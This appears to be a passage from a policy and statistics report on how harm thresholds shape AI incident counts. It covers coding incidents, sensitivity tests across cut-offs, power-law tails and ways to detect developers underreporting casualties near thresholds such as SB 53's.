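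4. Record low, best and high estimates for each kind of harm, and state in advance which one decides whether the incident counts.
5. Date every revision and keep the earlier versions.
6. Retain near misses and sub-threshold incidents, with the reason they didn't count. Link records that may describe the same event.

A language model can do the first pass, provided the two human coders don't see its labels. Double-coding then takes the most effort, so it should focus on incidents near the cut-off. Estimating three injuries instead of five rarely changes whether an incident meets a threshold of 50.

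### Coding the bear-spray incident

On 5 December 2018, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to reports that Allmendinger and colleagues quote, 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition, and another 30 received treatment at the scene. Someone coding this event for an incident database would have to decide whether it was an AI incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

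The two coders would probably disagree about whether AI was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues counted the accident as an AI system failure, but the passages they quote mention only a "robot" and "an automated machine". One coder might accept this because warehouse robots often use AI to recognise objects, while the other might object that a machine following a fixed program can also puncture a can. The right entry is "unclear" if the coding rule requires the source to establish that AI was used.

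| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Machine punctured a can of bear repellent | High |
| AI involved | Unclear | Low |
| Machine contributed to the harm | Yes | High |
| Number of incidents | One | High |
| Deaths | Low 0, best 0, high 1 | Medium |
| Killed or seriously injured | Low 1, best 24, high 54 | Low |

The low casualty estimate includes only the worker in critical condition, the best estimate includes everyone who went to hospital, and the high estimate also includes those treated at the scene. The first version of the record allows for one death because that worker might have died, and a dated revision could rule that out.

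If coders use the best estimate, the incident stays in the database, coded as below the cut-off. If they use the high estimate, it exceeds the cut-off, but they still can't count it as an AI incident until someone establishes what controlled the machine. Amazon's technical records could show this, but they wouldn't change the casualty count. The best estimate would rise to 51, just over the cut-off, if medical records showed that 27 of the 30 workers treated at the scene and all 24 who went to hospital had serious injuries.

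## Testing how much the results depend on the threshold

One doubtful casualty count, like that of the bear-spray accident, hardly matters in a list of thousands of incidents. But a high threshold may leave only five or six incidents, and reclassifying one can then change which danger looks worst. Analysts can test how much a conclusion depends on the definition by repeating the whole analysis under other defensible definitions.

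### The procedure

1. Write down every defensible cut-off, time window and coding rule, with a reason for each, before seeing any results. Analysts who choose afterwards tend to keep the options that support what they already believe.
2. Rebuild the list of incidents under each combination. This requires records of actual casualties, losses and dates, because nobody can apply a new cut-off to a record that says only "severe".
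3. Measure how much the lists overlap.
4. Estimate the effect of each risk factor again on every list, and report its size and uncertainty as well as its significance.
5. Publish every version, including those that produced no usable result.

Combining three cut-offs (10, 50 and 100 casualties), three ways of grouping incidents, two standards of evidence for AI's role and three casualty estimates (low, best and high) produces 54 lists.

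A simple measure of overlap is the number of incidents on both lists divided by the number on either. If one list has 40 incidents, another has 50 and they share 30, the overlap is 30 out of 60, or 50%. When two lists differ only in their cut-off, every incident on the shorter one is also on the longer one, so the overlap depends only on their lengths. The measure is more useful for comparing coding rules, which can produce lists of the same length that contain different incidents.

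Suppose researchers compare 1,000 AI agents that act without human approval with 1,000 that need it. At a low cut-off, 60 of the unsupervised agents and 30 of the supervised ones cause an incident. The ratio is 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1. At a high cut-off, the numbers are 6 and 3. The ratio is still 2.0, but the interval widens to 0.5 to 8.0. The result is no longer statistically significant, only because there are fewer incidents to compare. This is part of what happened with ethnic diversity in the civil war lists.

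The longer list also contains the nine large incidents, so it is better to compare small and large incidents in separate bands. The counts are 54 and 27 for small incidents and 6 and 3 for large ones, a ratio of 2.0 in both bands.

### Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Psychologists and statisticians developed two methods for handling so many versions at once. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed the first in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They pointed out that researchers make many choices when turning raw records into a dataset, so they could have built many different datasets from the same records. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on all the reasonable ones.

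Steegen and colleagues reanalyzed a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes. The original researchers had to make choices such as how to estimate a woman's fertile days and whom to count as single. Steegen and colleagues varied these choices to build more than 100 versions of the data, and found that the published effects were significant in some versions but not in many others. Setting a harm threshold is the same kind of choice, because it determines which recorded harms count as incidents.

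In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) added a way to display and test the results. They first list the specifications that are sensible, statistically valid and not redundant. Then they plot the estimates in order of size and mark the choices that produced each estimate below it. A reader could quickly see, for example, that all the largest estimates came from lists with a cut-off of 100.

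Their last step is to test all the specifications jointly. The specifications share most of their data, so 54 results that agree are far from 54 independent confirmations. In the agent example, researchers would randomly shuffle the labels "supervised" and "unsupervised", run all 54 specifications again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If shuffled labels often produced a typical estimate as large as the real one, the real one could easily be due to chance. Simonsohn and colleagues applied this test to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Few of their 1,728 specifications gave a significant result, and the joint test gave no good evidence for the claim.

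Both methods depend on which options the analyst includes. Including ten nearly identical cut-offs will make a result look robust, and including unreasonable options can make a sound result look weak.

Cut-offs of 50 and 10,000 deaths define different events, whereas different ways of estimating fertile days are attempts to measure the same thing. If a risk factor matters at one cut-off but not the other, averaging the two estimates would hide that difference, which is the most useful finding. Analysts should therefore combine results only when the versions differ in arbitrary details, such as whether a window is five or six months, and report results for very different cut-offs separately.

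### How fast the counts fall

Before collecting any data, a drafter can estimate how many incidents are likely to meet each cut-off. The sizes of wars, earthquakes and many other disasters roughly follow a power law, at least among the larger events. Under a power law where the smallest incident has one casualty, the share of incidents with at least *u* casualties is *u*^−α. A smaller α means that more of the incidents are very large. The table starts from 200 incidents with at least one casualty.

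| Cut-off | Incidents expected if alpha is 1 | Incidents expected if alpha is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 casualties | 4 | 13 |
| 100 casualties | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000 casualties | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The gap between the columns widens from a factor of about three to a factor of eight, so a modest error in alpha matters most for the worst events. Data on those events are also the least useful for correcting the error. The chance of seeing no incident above 1,000 casualties is 82% if alpha is 1 and 20% if it is 0.7, so seeing none is weak evidence for the lighter tail (alpha = 1). Counts at 50 casualties are much better for telling the two values apart, which is another reason to keep records of incidents well below a catastrophic cut-off.

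Even if all 200 incidents followed a power law exactly, an estimate of alpha would be uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. If the true alpha were 1, the estimate of the expected number of incidents above 1,000 casualties could then be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.5.

### What the sizes of wars can support

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested how far such reasoning can go, using the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project recorded from 1823 to 2003. A power law fitted well only for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so the fit supports no conclusion about smaller wars.

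Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the method for choosing that starting point in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009). They try each observed size as the start and fit a power law to the events at or above it. They then keep the start that gives the smallest maximum gap between the fitted curve and the actual cumulative distribution. Starting too low includes events that don't follow the power law, and starting too high throws away data. Engineers who study power cuts also fit only the large events, as in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026).

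The starting point matters a lot for AI because there are so few large incidents. If the pattern held only from 30 casualties upwards, just seven of the 200 incidents in the example would be usable. The estimate of alpha could then range from about 0.3 to 1.7, and the expected number of incidents above 1,000 casualties from 2.4 to 0.02, a roughly hundredfold range that is too wide to base policy on.

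Readers also have to check which exponent a paper reports. Clauset's exponent of 1.53 describes how the probability of each exact size falls as size increases. The share of wars above a given size falls with an exponent one lower, 0.53, which implies that about 7% of the wars above the starting point would kill at least a million people in battle. Using 1.53 to calculate that share would give 0.05%.

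A good fit doesn't prove that a power law is correct. Other curves, such as the log-normal, often fit the same data about as well and predict far fewer enormous events. A power law also has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to events that kill or injure more people than exist.

Clauset found that the small number of very large wars between states since 1945 would not be unusual even if the process that produces wars hadn't changed. The quiet period would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Many people take it as evidence that the world has become more peaceful, but the record of large wars is still too short to show whether it has. Frontier AI has a far shorter record, so it would be even harder to establish from AI catastrophes alone that safety rules have reduced their rate.

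### What an empty category means

If a catastrophe has the same chance *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the largest value that gives such a record at least a 5% chance, which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Years without an event | Exact upper limit on the yearly chance | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
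| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

One year without a reported catastrophe under a new reporting law is therefore almost no evidence about how likely catastrophes are. It would take about 300 such years to show that the yearly chance is below 1%.

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true chance. After ten years with no recorded event, the true chance might be 20% or one in a million, and an analyst needs other evidence, such as near misses, to judge which is more likely. The rule also assumes that the record would include every qualifying event. If officials would have learned of only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

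### Modelling severity directly

All of these difficulties come partly from reducing each event to a yes or a no. A researcher can instead keep the number of casualties and study what makes it larger or smaller. *Beyond Zeroes and Ones* (Chaudoin, Peskowitz and Stanton, 2014) does this for battle deaths in civil conflicts from 1960 to 2008. The number of deaths in a country in a single year ranged from 0 to 115,000. Angola's civil war alone ranged from 25 to 20,000 deaths a year, a difference that disappears if each year is recorded only as having a conflict or not.

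They estimated that a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income per person (multiplying income by about 2.7) leads to 321 fewer battle deaths in the same year and 720 fewer in the long run. The long-run figure is higher because violence persists. If about 55% of any change in deaths carries over to the following year, the total reduction is a little more than twice the first year's. Both estimates were about twice what they would have obtained from data showing only whether there was a conflict.

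War can also make a country poorer, so the researchers used changes in income that came from the fortunes of a country's export partners, excluding its neighbours, rather than simply comparing rich and poor countries. They also found a difference in how quickly violence subsides that a yes-or-no measure couldn't have shown. After a sudden rise in violence, deaths fell halfway back within a year in the richest 5% of cases, but took more than nine years to do so in the poorest 5%.

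Lacina had earlier found no link between income and deaths, but had studied only 114 cases, each with more than 900 deaths. Chaudoin and colleagues also included years without any conflict. The two studies also differ in method, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, the comparison shows that modelling severity doesn't remove the threshold problem, because researchers still have to choose which cases to include. Chaudoin and colleagues used Uppsala data, which have their own cut-off and count a year with 20 battle deaths as zero. Average effects measured in deaths can also depend heavily on a few very large wars.

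A two-part model estimates whether an event happens separately from how bad it is. *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025) used this approach for the years 1991 to 2015. The first part estimated whether drought makes conflict more likely in an area. The second estimated the number of deaths, distinguishing places with no deaths because conflict was never likely from places where conflict was likely but nobody happened to die.

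Michelini combined 8 regions, 4 map resolutions, 3 types of conflict and 14 time periods into 1,344 possible specifications, although some of the models produced no result. Of the many social, political and economic conditions tested, only a place's risk of conflict before the drought consistently changed the effect of drought on the number of deaths. The other conditions seemed to matter mainly because they contributed to that risk.

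The study reports only patterns that hold across specifications. This guards against chance findings, but it would be the wrong rule for an auditor of harm thresholds, who needs to know about effects that appear at one cut-off but not at another. Michelini defined drought as one standard deviation drier than normal and did not vary this cut-off across specifications.

A two-part model could compare the chatbots and industrial agents in the earlier example without a cut-off. But it needs a casualty or loss figure for every incident, including small ones, and most AI databases don't have that.

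### AI incidents at each severity level

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to rate the severity of events in the AI Incident Database. It now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the Tracker rates ten categories of harm separately and doesn't treat a given level as equally bad in all of them. An incident can be severe for privacy and negligible for physical safety. Counting incidents by overall severity therefore requires a further rule, such as using each incident's highest rating.

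*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports some counts from a June 2026 copy of the data, which has 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 (negligible harm) and only 10 were at level 5. Raising the cut-off from level 1 to level 2 therefore removes at least 77.8% of the incidents, and raising it to level 5 leaves 0.7%.

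Those ten incidents are fewer than the number of rating mistakes one might expect. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Mylius's spot checks suggested the severity rating was one or two points off for about 20% of incidents, and that two human experts in a later pilot agreed only weakly on severity (a kappa of 0.31). If the model wrongly gave the top rating to just 0.5% of the incidents that should have been rated lower, about seven of the ten would be errors.

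Severity levels also don't line up with legal cut-offs. A presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, shows a scale that researchers adapted from Mylius's for a survey of experts. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4 covers losses from $100 million to $100 billion. SB 53's cut-offs of 50 people and $1 billion fall inside these levels, so nobody could count qualifying incidents from the ratings alone. Level 5 starts at $100 billion. It is hard to believe that ten AI incidents each caused losses that large, so either the Tracker's top level starts much lower or the model overrated the incidents.

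Two smaller sets have complete counts. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* contains 100 incidents that people at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology coded by hand. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 75 incidents involving self-driving cars. The table shows how many incidents remain at each minimum level.

| Minimum severity | Hand-coded set, unclear cases left out | Hand-coded set, unclear cases included | Self-driving cars |
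|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 83 | 99 | 75 |
| Minor | 37 | 53 | 42 |
| Moderate or substantial | 18 | 34 | 3 |
| Severe | 6 | 22 | 0 |

In the hand-coded set, 16 incidents have unclear severity. They hardly affect the total at the lowest level, but they could raise it from 6 to 22 at the "severe" level. One more incident has no listed rating, and if it belongs to the top level, "critical", every count for that set rises by one. Eight incidents in the set were fatal, and "severe" is supposed to include a small number of deaths, so at least one fatal incident must be unclear or rated too low.

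The zero for self-driving cars is wrong as a measure of physical harm, because the 75 incidents include fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Abraham and colleagues explain that they had to use ratings of impact on national security, which need not reflect injuries. Applying the rule for empty categories to this zero would therefore give a limit on national security impact, not on physical harm.

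### Two sensitivity tests on AI data

Abraham and colleagues also tested their own cut-offs. They sorted each of 128 months into phases such as "rapid expansion" according to how many self-driving incidents the AI Incident Database recorded. At one value of the upper cut-off, the share of months in the worst phase dropped from 30% to 10% because 26 months changed phase at once. Changing the lower cut-off within the range they tried made no difference, and the latest month stayed in "rapid expansion" throughout. The classification of that month is therefore reliable as a description of the database, but any statement about how often the worst phase occurs is not.

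*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranked categories of harm from the AIAAIC repository with an index based on the order of severity levels. The ranking barely changed when up to 80% of the annotations were removed or the severity levels were randomly reordered. Removing data at random is a good test of whether a sample is large enough, though it can't reveal incidents that never reached the repository. Stability under reordering is less reassuring, because it means the ranking can't depend much on which harms are severe.

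The choice of index mattered far more. Giudici and colleagues applied two indices to the Tracker's data. The earlier one, applied to direct harm, ranked malicious content first and environmental harm last. The newer one, which combines direct, indirect and inferred harm, ranked all ten categories in exactly the reverse order.

The reversal happens because the newer indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels. A category therefore scores highly when nearly all its incidents have the same rating, even if that rating is "negligible". Environmental harm scores 0.461 on one of these indices, which would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating for all three types of harm. An older version of the Tracker, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, had only one incident above the negligible level for direct environmental damage. Giudici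 and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't by itself mean greater severity, yet they still suggest that such categories may deserve closer attention. Environmental harm scores highly mostly because almost none of its incidents are rated above negligible.

### Media coverage and changing technology

Changing the threshold cannot recover incidents that nobody reported. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the AI Incident Database with a much fuller record. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state had 0 to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two was only 0.12. After the company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its reported collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because of the news coverage.

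Press attention is also heavy-tailed. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found an average of about five reports each, with a few incidents attracting far more. An analyst who measured severity by the number of articles would find a convincing power law, but it would describe journalists' interest rather than the number of victims.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias affects both years equally. This holds only if the bias is constant, and in news-based data it changes. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) notes that some came from editors working through older reports, which creates clusters. Sorting incidents by event date instead of entry date removes part of this problem. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend giving no classification when the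 plausible range of an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, which would exclude many claims about AI catastrophes.

Technology changes the underlying risk as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents per unit of use are becoming rarer while the largest losses are growing. The cut-off then determines whether AI seems to be getting safer. Suppose the number of incidents with at least one casualty falls from 200 a year to 100, but alpha falls from 1 to 0.7. The number with at least 50 casualties rises from 4 to about 6, and the expected number with at least 1,000 rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The trend changes from downward to upward once the cut-off exceeds about ten casualties.

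Pooling the two years would hide this. Estimating the trend separately for each generation of models would reveal it, but would leave even fewer severe incidents in each group. Publishing the trend at several cut-offs, with the number of incidents used for each, at least lets readers see where it changes direction and how little data there is above that point.

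## Finding and discouraging manipulation near the threshold

Repeating an analysis at several cut-offs doesn't help if the recorded figures are wrong, and the organisation that supplies a figure often benefits if it is low. If an attack has 52 victims and the developer reports 48, the incident falls below a cut-off of 50. The developer may also be the only one with the logs that show what its model did.

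### Ways to stay below a threshold

Each method in the table has an honest counterpart that can look the same from outside. The examples are invented.

| Method | Example | Honest counterpart | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | A company reports 48 serious injuries and leaves out five doubtful ones | Doctors don't yet know how badly the five people were hurt | Whether the company's early estimates are also too low far from the cut-off |
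| Splitting | A company files one attack with 60 victims as three attacks with 20 each | Three unrelated groups carried out the attacks | Whether one repair would have stopped all three |
| Disputing the cause | A company says the attackers would have succeeded without its model | The same instructions were in a textbook | Whether the company applies the same test when it has nothing to lose |
| Delay | A company calls its inquiry "preliminary" for two months so that the reporting period doesn't begin | Investigators can't yet tell whether the model was involved | When staff first told each other that it was |
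| Rewriting | A company raises its own definition of severe harm as a model approaches it | Better tests show that the old definition caught harmless models | Which past models and incidents change category |

US railroads must report accidents that cause more than a set amount of damage. *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), a congressional audit by GAO, compared railroads' reports with their internal records. In 171 accidents, the railroads had understated the damage by 52%, or $3.5 million. They had also reported 2,176 lost workdays for a group of injured employees who had missed 8,023. Low figures like these don't prove on their own that anyone meant to deceive.

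The auditors blamed poor procedures. Railroads often reported the first estimate from the scene, while the one railroad that waited for its repair shops' figures reported accurately. An early estimate can be too low simply because it leaves out damage that nobody has found yet. Accidents far above the cut-off help to distinguish this from manipulation, because understating their damage doesn't remove the duty to report. If early estimates for those accidents fall just as far below the final figures, incomplete information is the more likely cause.

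Governments have a strong incentive to undercount the people they kill, because a high death toll can lead to prosecutions or sanctions. The government responsible often controls the site and the records, and decides which of the dead to call combatants. Its opponents may have an incentive to overcount. If an AI targeting system contributed to 80 civilian deaths and the army acknowledged 30, a database that relied on official figures would code the event as below a cut-off of 50. Coders should therefore record each figure with its source.

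### The density test and the bunching estimator

It is hard to prove that one company manipulated its figures, but if many do, there will be an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of a cut-off, a pattern called bunching.

The economist Justin McCrary developed the standard test for this in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. It assumes that, without manipulation, the number of incidents changes smoothly with their size, so it should not jump at a cut-off that matters only because a rule uses it. An analyst sorts the reports by size into narrow bins, none of which spans the cut-off, and fits a separate smooth curve to the bins on each side. The analyst then compares the logarithms of the two curves' heights at the cut-off. If the difference is large relative to its standard error, chance is unlikely to explain it.

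McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates can't fine-tune the result, and found no jump. He did find one in House members' votes on bills, where party leaders can count their supporters in advance and hold back a bill that would narrowly fail.

The bunching estimator measures how many reports moved. The analyst sets aside the reports near the cut-off, fits a curve to the rest and uses that curve to predict how many reports there should have been in the gap.

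Suppose a regulator receives a report of every incident with at least ten casualties and investigates those with 50 or more. The curve predicts 20 reports with 40 to 49 casualties and 16 with 50 to 59, but the regulator receives 30 and 6. About ten reporters probably lowered their figures, since there are ten more reports than predicted just below the cut-off and ten fewer just above it. Those ten would be more than 60% of the reports predicted just above the cut-off. The curve predicts about ten reports with 50 to 55 casualties, so each reporter could have avoided investigation by leaving out six casualties or fewer.

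If the predictions are right, 36 reports would split at least this unevenly by chance only about once in 2,300 times. But the result depends on the curve the analyst assumed. If large incidents are rarer than that, and the right predictions are 26 and 10, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and the estimated number of moved reports would fall from ten to four.

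The test also weakens quickly as the number of reports falls. With a quarter as many, the curve would predict 5 reports below the cut-off and 4 above. If two of the four companies above the cut-off lowered their figures, the regulator would see 7 below and 2 above. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 16% of the time, so half the companies above the cut-off could have cheated without producing a statistically significant result.

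Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 published studies and found that over 44% could not rule out a 50% jump at the cut-off. Failing to rule out a jump is not evidence that one exists, so Fitzgerald goes too far in concluding that meaningful manipulation is still widespread in such studies. But the proposed remedy, an equivalence test, is sensible. It starts by assuming a large jump and checks whether the data are precise enough to reject it. A regulator who wants to say that companies report honestly should use this test.

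Innocent behaviour can also produce bunching. Someone who counts 53 victims may write "about 50", and since SB 53 covers only incidents with *more than* 50, rounding would move that incident below the cut-off. A company might also limit a risky trial to 49 people because of the rule, which involves no misreporting and means the trial can harm fewer people.

Both tests need reports from above and below the cut-off. If the regulator in the example had collected only incidents with 50 or more casualties, it would have received the six reports but could not have detected the excess below 50.

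### Evidence from other reporting rules

**Data breaches.** US health-care organisations must report breaches of patient data to the Department of Health and Human Services. In its 2024 breach report to Congress, HHS said it had opened investigations into all reported breaches affecting 500 or more people, but into only two smaller ones. An organisation with 510 affected patients therefore has good reason to look for 11 it can exclude, which would bring its count below 500 and make an investigation much less likely.

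But reports also pile up at 500 because organisations that don't know how many patients a breach affected can enter 500 as a placeholder. Bluesight's *A note about 500 breach markers* says that 10% of reports in the 2024 data used this placeholder. One came from Change Healthcare, whose breach affected an estimated third of the US population. A density test could easily detect these placeholders, although they reflect unfinished counts and are on the *unfavourable* side of the cut-off. They could also hide real bunching just below 500, so analysts should use final figures or leave the placeholders out.

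The best evidence of how much a reporting cut-off can distort a trend comes from data on toxic chemicals. US factories must report their releases of a listed chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it, which for most reporting facilities in Massachusetts is 10,000 pounds a year. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) used the state's unusually detailed records to estimate how much pollution goes unreported when a facility's use falls below the cut-off. Between 1990 and 1999, facilities stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. They gave a reason in about a third of these cases, and in 66% of those, the reason was that they still used the chemical but in amounts below the cut-off.

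In the worst case, where these facilities kept releasing as much as they had last reported, the cut-off would account for 40% of the apparent fall in pollution. Rankings that sort facilities into four groups by pollution could be wrong up to 45% of the time. The true distortion is probably smaller, because a facility that uses less of a chemical usually releases less too. The figures also don't measure cheating, since using 9,900 pounds without reporting it is legal. Similarly, a developer could train a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would put the model outside SB 53 without making it noticeably safer.

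*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) examined a programme in which the US safety regulator prioritised inspections of workplaces with injury rates above a cut-off, which in one year was 15 cases per 100 full-time workers. Being just above the cut-off raised the chance of an inspection by about 23 percentage points, so employers had a reason to report a slightly lower rate. But in a sample of 154,808 observations, the distribution of reported rates was smooth at the cut-off, with no bunching below it.

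Li and Singleton's explanation is that employers reported their injuries before the regulator set the cut-off, so they didn't know which number to stay below. This is plausible but incomplete, because the cut-off stayed the same in some years and employers could have guessed it. Inspectors also audited employers' past records, which may have deterred cheating. The large sample makes this null result far more informative than one from a few dozen reports. But the result can't rule out under-reporting at every level, which would leave no step at the cut-off. The cut-off was also for inspections, and employers may behave differently when a cut-off decides whether they have to report at all.

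### What the record shows for AI

Severe AI incidents are too rare for either test, and California keeps developers' reports confidential. For now, the usable evidence is what companies changed in their frameworks, when they changed it and what reasons they gave.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a good example because the company published its reasons. The revision narrowed what the framework covered by removing persuasion and moving nuclear risks to a research list. Other changes made the framework more demanding, such as a new requirement for reports on how OpenAI designs its safeguards and checks that they work. Whether the revised framework looks weaker or stronger depends on which of these changes a reader counts. OpenAI said that it wanted to focus more sharply on the most important risks and give its staff clearer guidance. It also said that it needed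 automated tests that could keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which came without a major new training run.

The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Announcing these conditions in advance is better than inventing them after a competitor's release, but OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met. A rival's carelessness also doesn't make OpenAI's own models less dangerous.

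OpenAI started rewriting its framework soon after the Hugging Face break-in. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because a company would do the same whether it had learned from the break-in or wanted to avoid its own definition. OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical under the old wording, which is better evidence because it means the company didn't use the rewrite to escape that rating.

A company can also change a threshold's effect without editing its text, by interpreting it more narrowly. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company said it had always intended that interpretation. An auditor who compares only the published versions of a framework would miss such a dispute, so companies should also publish dated interpretations of their thresholds.

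The most useful check on a revision is to apply the old and new texts to the same models and incidents. If three existing models were High under the old text but would not be under the new one, the company should explain each of those changes specifically. For example, being unable to measure a risk is a reason to drop a test, but not to raise a casualty figure from 1,000 to 10,000. It also matters whether the company proposed the change before it had seen the models' test results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a material change to their framework, and a justification for it, within 30 days. The justification would be much more useful if it had to list every model and incident that changed category.

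### Remedies and what they cost

The injury programme suggests an inexpensive remedy, which is to choose the cut-off for audits after the reports arrive. A regulator could collect every developer's casualty estimates for the year and then decide to audit every estimate above 35. This wouldn't work for the duty to report itself, because a state can't fairly punish a company for not reporting if the state hadn't published the threshold.

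Graded levels reduce the reward for slightly underreporting casualties. Suppose an incident with 50 or more casualties costs a company $10 million in investigations and delays, and a smaller one costs nothing. A company with 52 casualties then saves $10 million by leaving out three of them. If the cost instead rose by $2 million at each of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 casualties, the same omission would save $2 million. But reported counts could then bunch just below five thresholds instead of one, and companies would have a new reason to hide incidents with 10 to 49 casualties.

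Several overlapping criteria are harder to evade than one. If a company could argue its way below any one criterion half the time, and the outcomes were independent, it would escape all three of a set of three only one time in eight. In practice the outcomes are not independent, because a company that persuades officials that its model didn't cause the harm escapes all three at once. Each extra criterion also means developers have more to monitor and makes it harder for them to know in advance whether an incident counts.

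Requiring companies to report low, best and high estimates of casualties would make doubtful cases visible. A company that reported 48 casualties would also have to disclose that there could be 60, and officials could then ask questions. But if penalties depended on the confirmed number, the company might not know for months whether it had broken the law. Companies could also understate the high estimate.

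If companies must group incidents that share a cause, they can't avoid the threshold by splitting one harm into several incidents. But they also can't be sure early on whether an incident is reportable, as they could under a single-incident rule. Under a six-month grouping rule, an incident with 30 victims in January could become reportable in June because of another with 25. Companies would then argue about whether incidents share a cause instead of how many victims each had. Grouping is still an improvement where splitting is easy, as it is with fraud or repeated cyberattacks.

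Outside coders have no stake in a low figure, provided the developer doesn't choose or pay them. But they are expensive, because having two coders each spend a day on each of 500 incidents would take 1,000 working days, or about four and a half years of one person's time. They would also need access to confidential logs, would still disagree about some cases, and could code only what the company had recorded.

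Access to records below the mandatory reporting threshold reduces legal certainty the least, because the threshold itself does not change. It would also give analysts the below-threshold data that both tests need. It fits the design of SB 53, which Singer and colleagues describe as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

Missing records can be a warning sign. *OCR announces initiative to more widely investigate breaches* (2016) reports that the HHS office responsible for health data told regional staff they could consider a lack of small-breach reports when comparing an organisation with similar ones. Such a gap is stronger evidence of underreporting when small incidents are common. If similar companies recorded an average of three a year, an honest company would have about a 5% chance of recording none in a year, but if they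 averaged 40, a year with none would be almost impossible by chance.

The comparison can also mislead officials. A company that monitors its models closely will record more small incidents than a careless one, so officials who treat a high count as a sign of danger will punish good monitoring. The records also contain users' private data and details of unfixed flaws, and reading them takes time. A regulator with few staff could inspect a random sample of each developer's records every year, so that every sub-threshold incident would have some chance of being checked.
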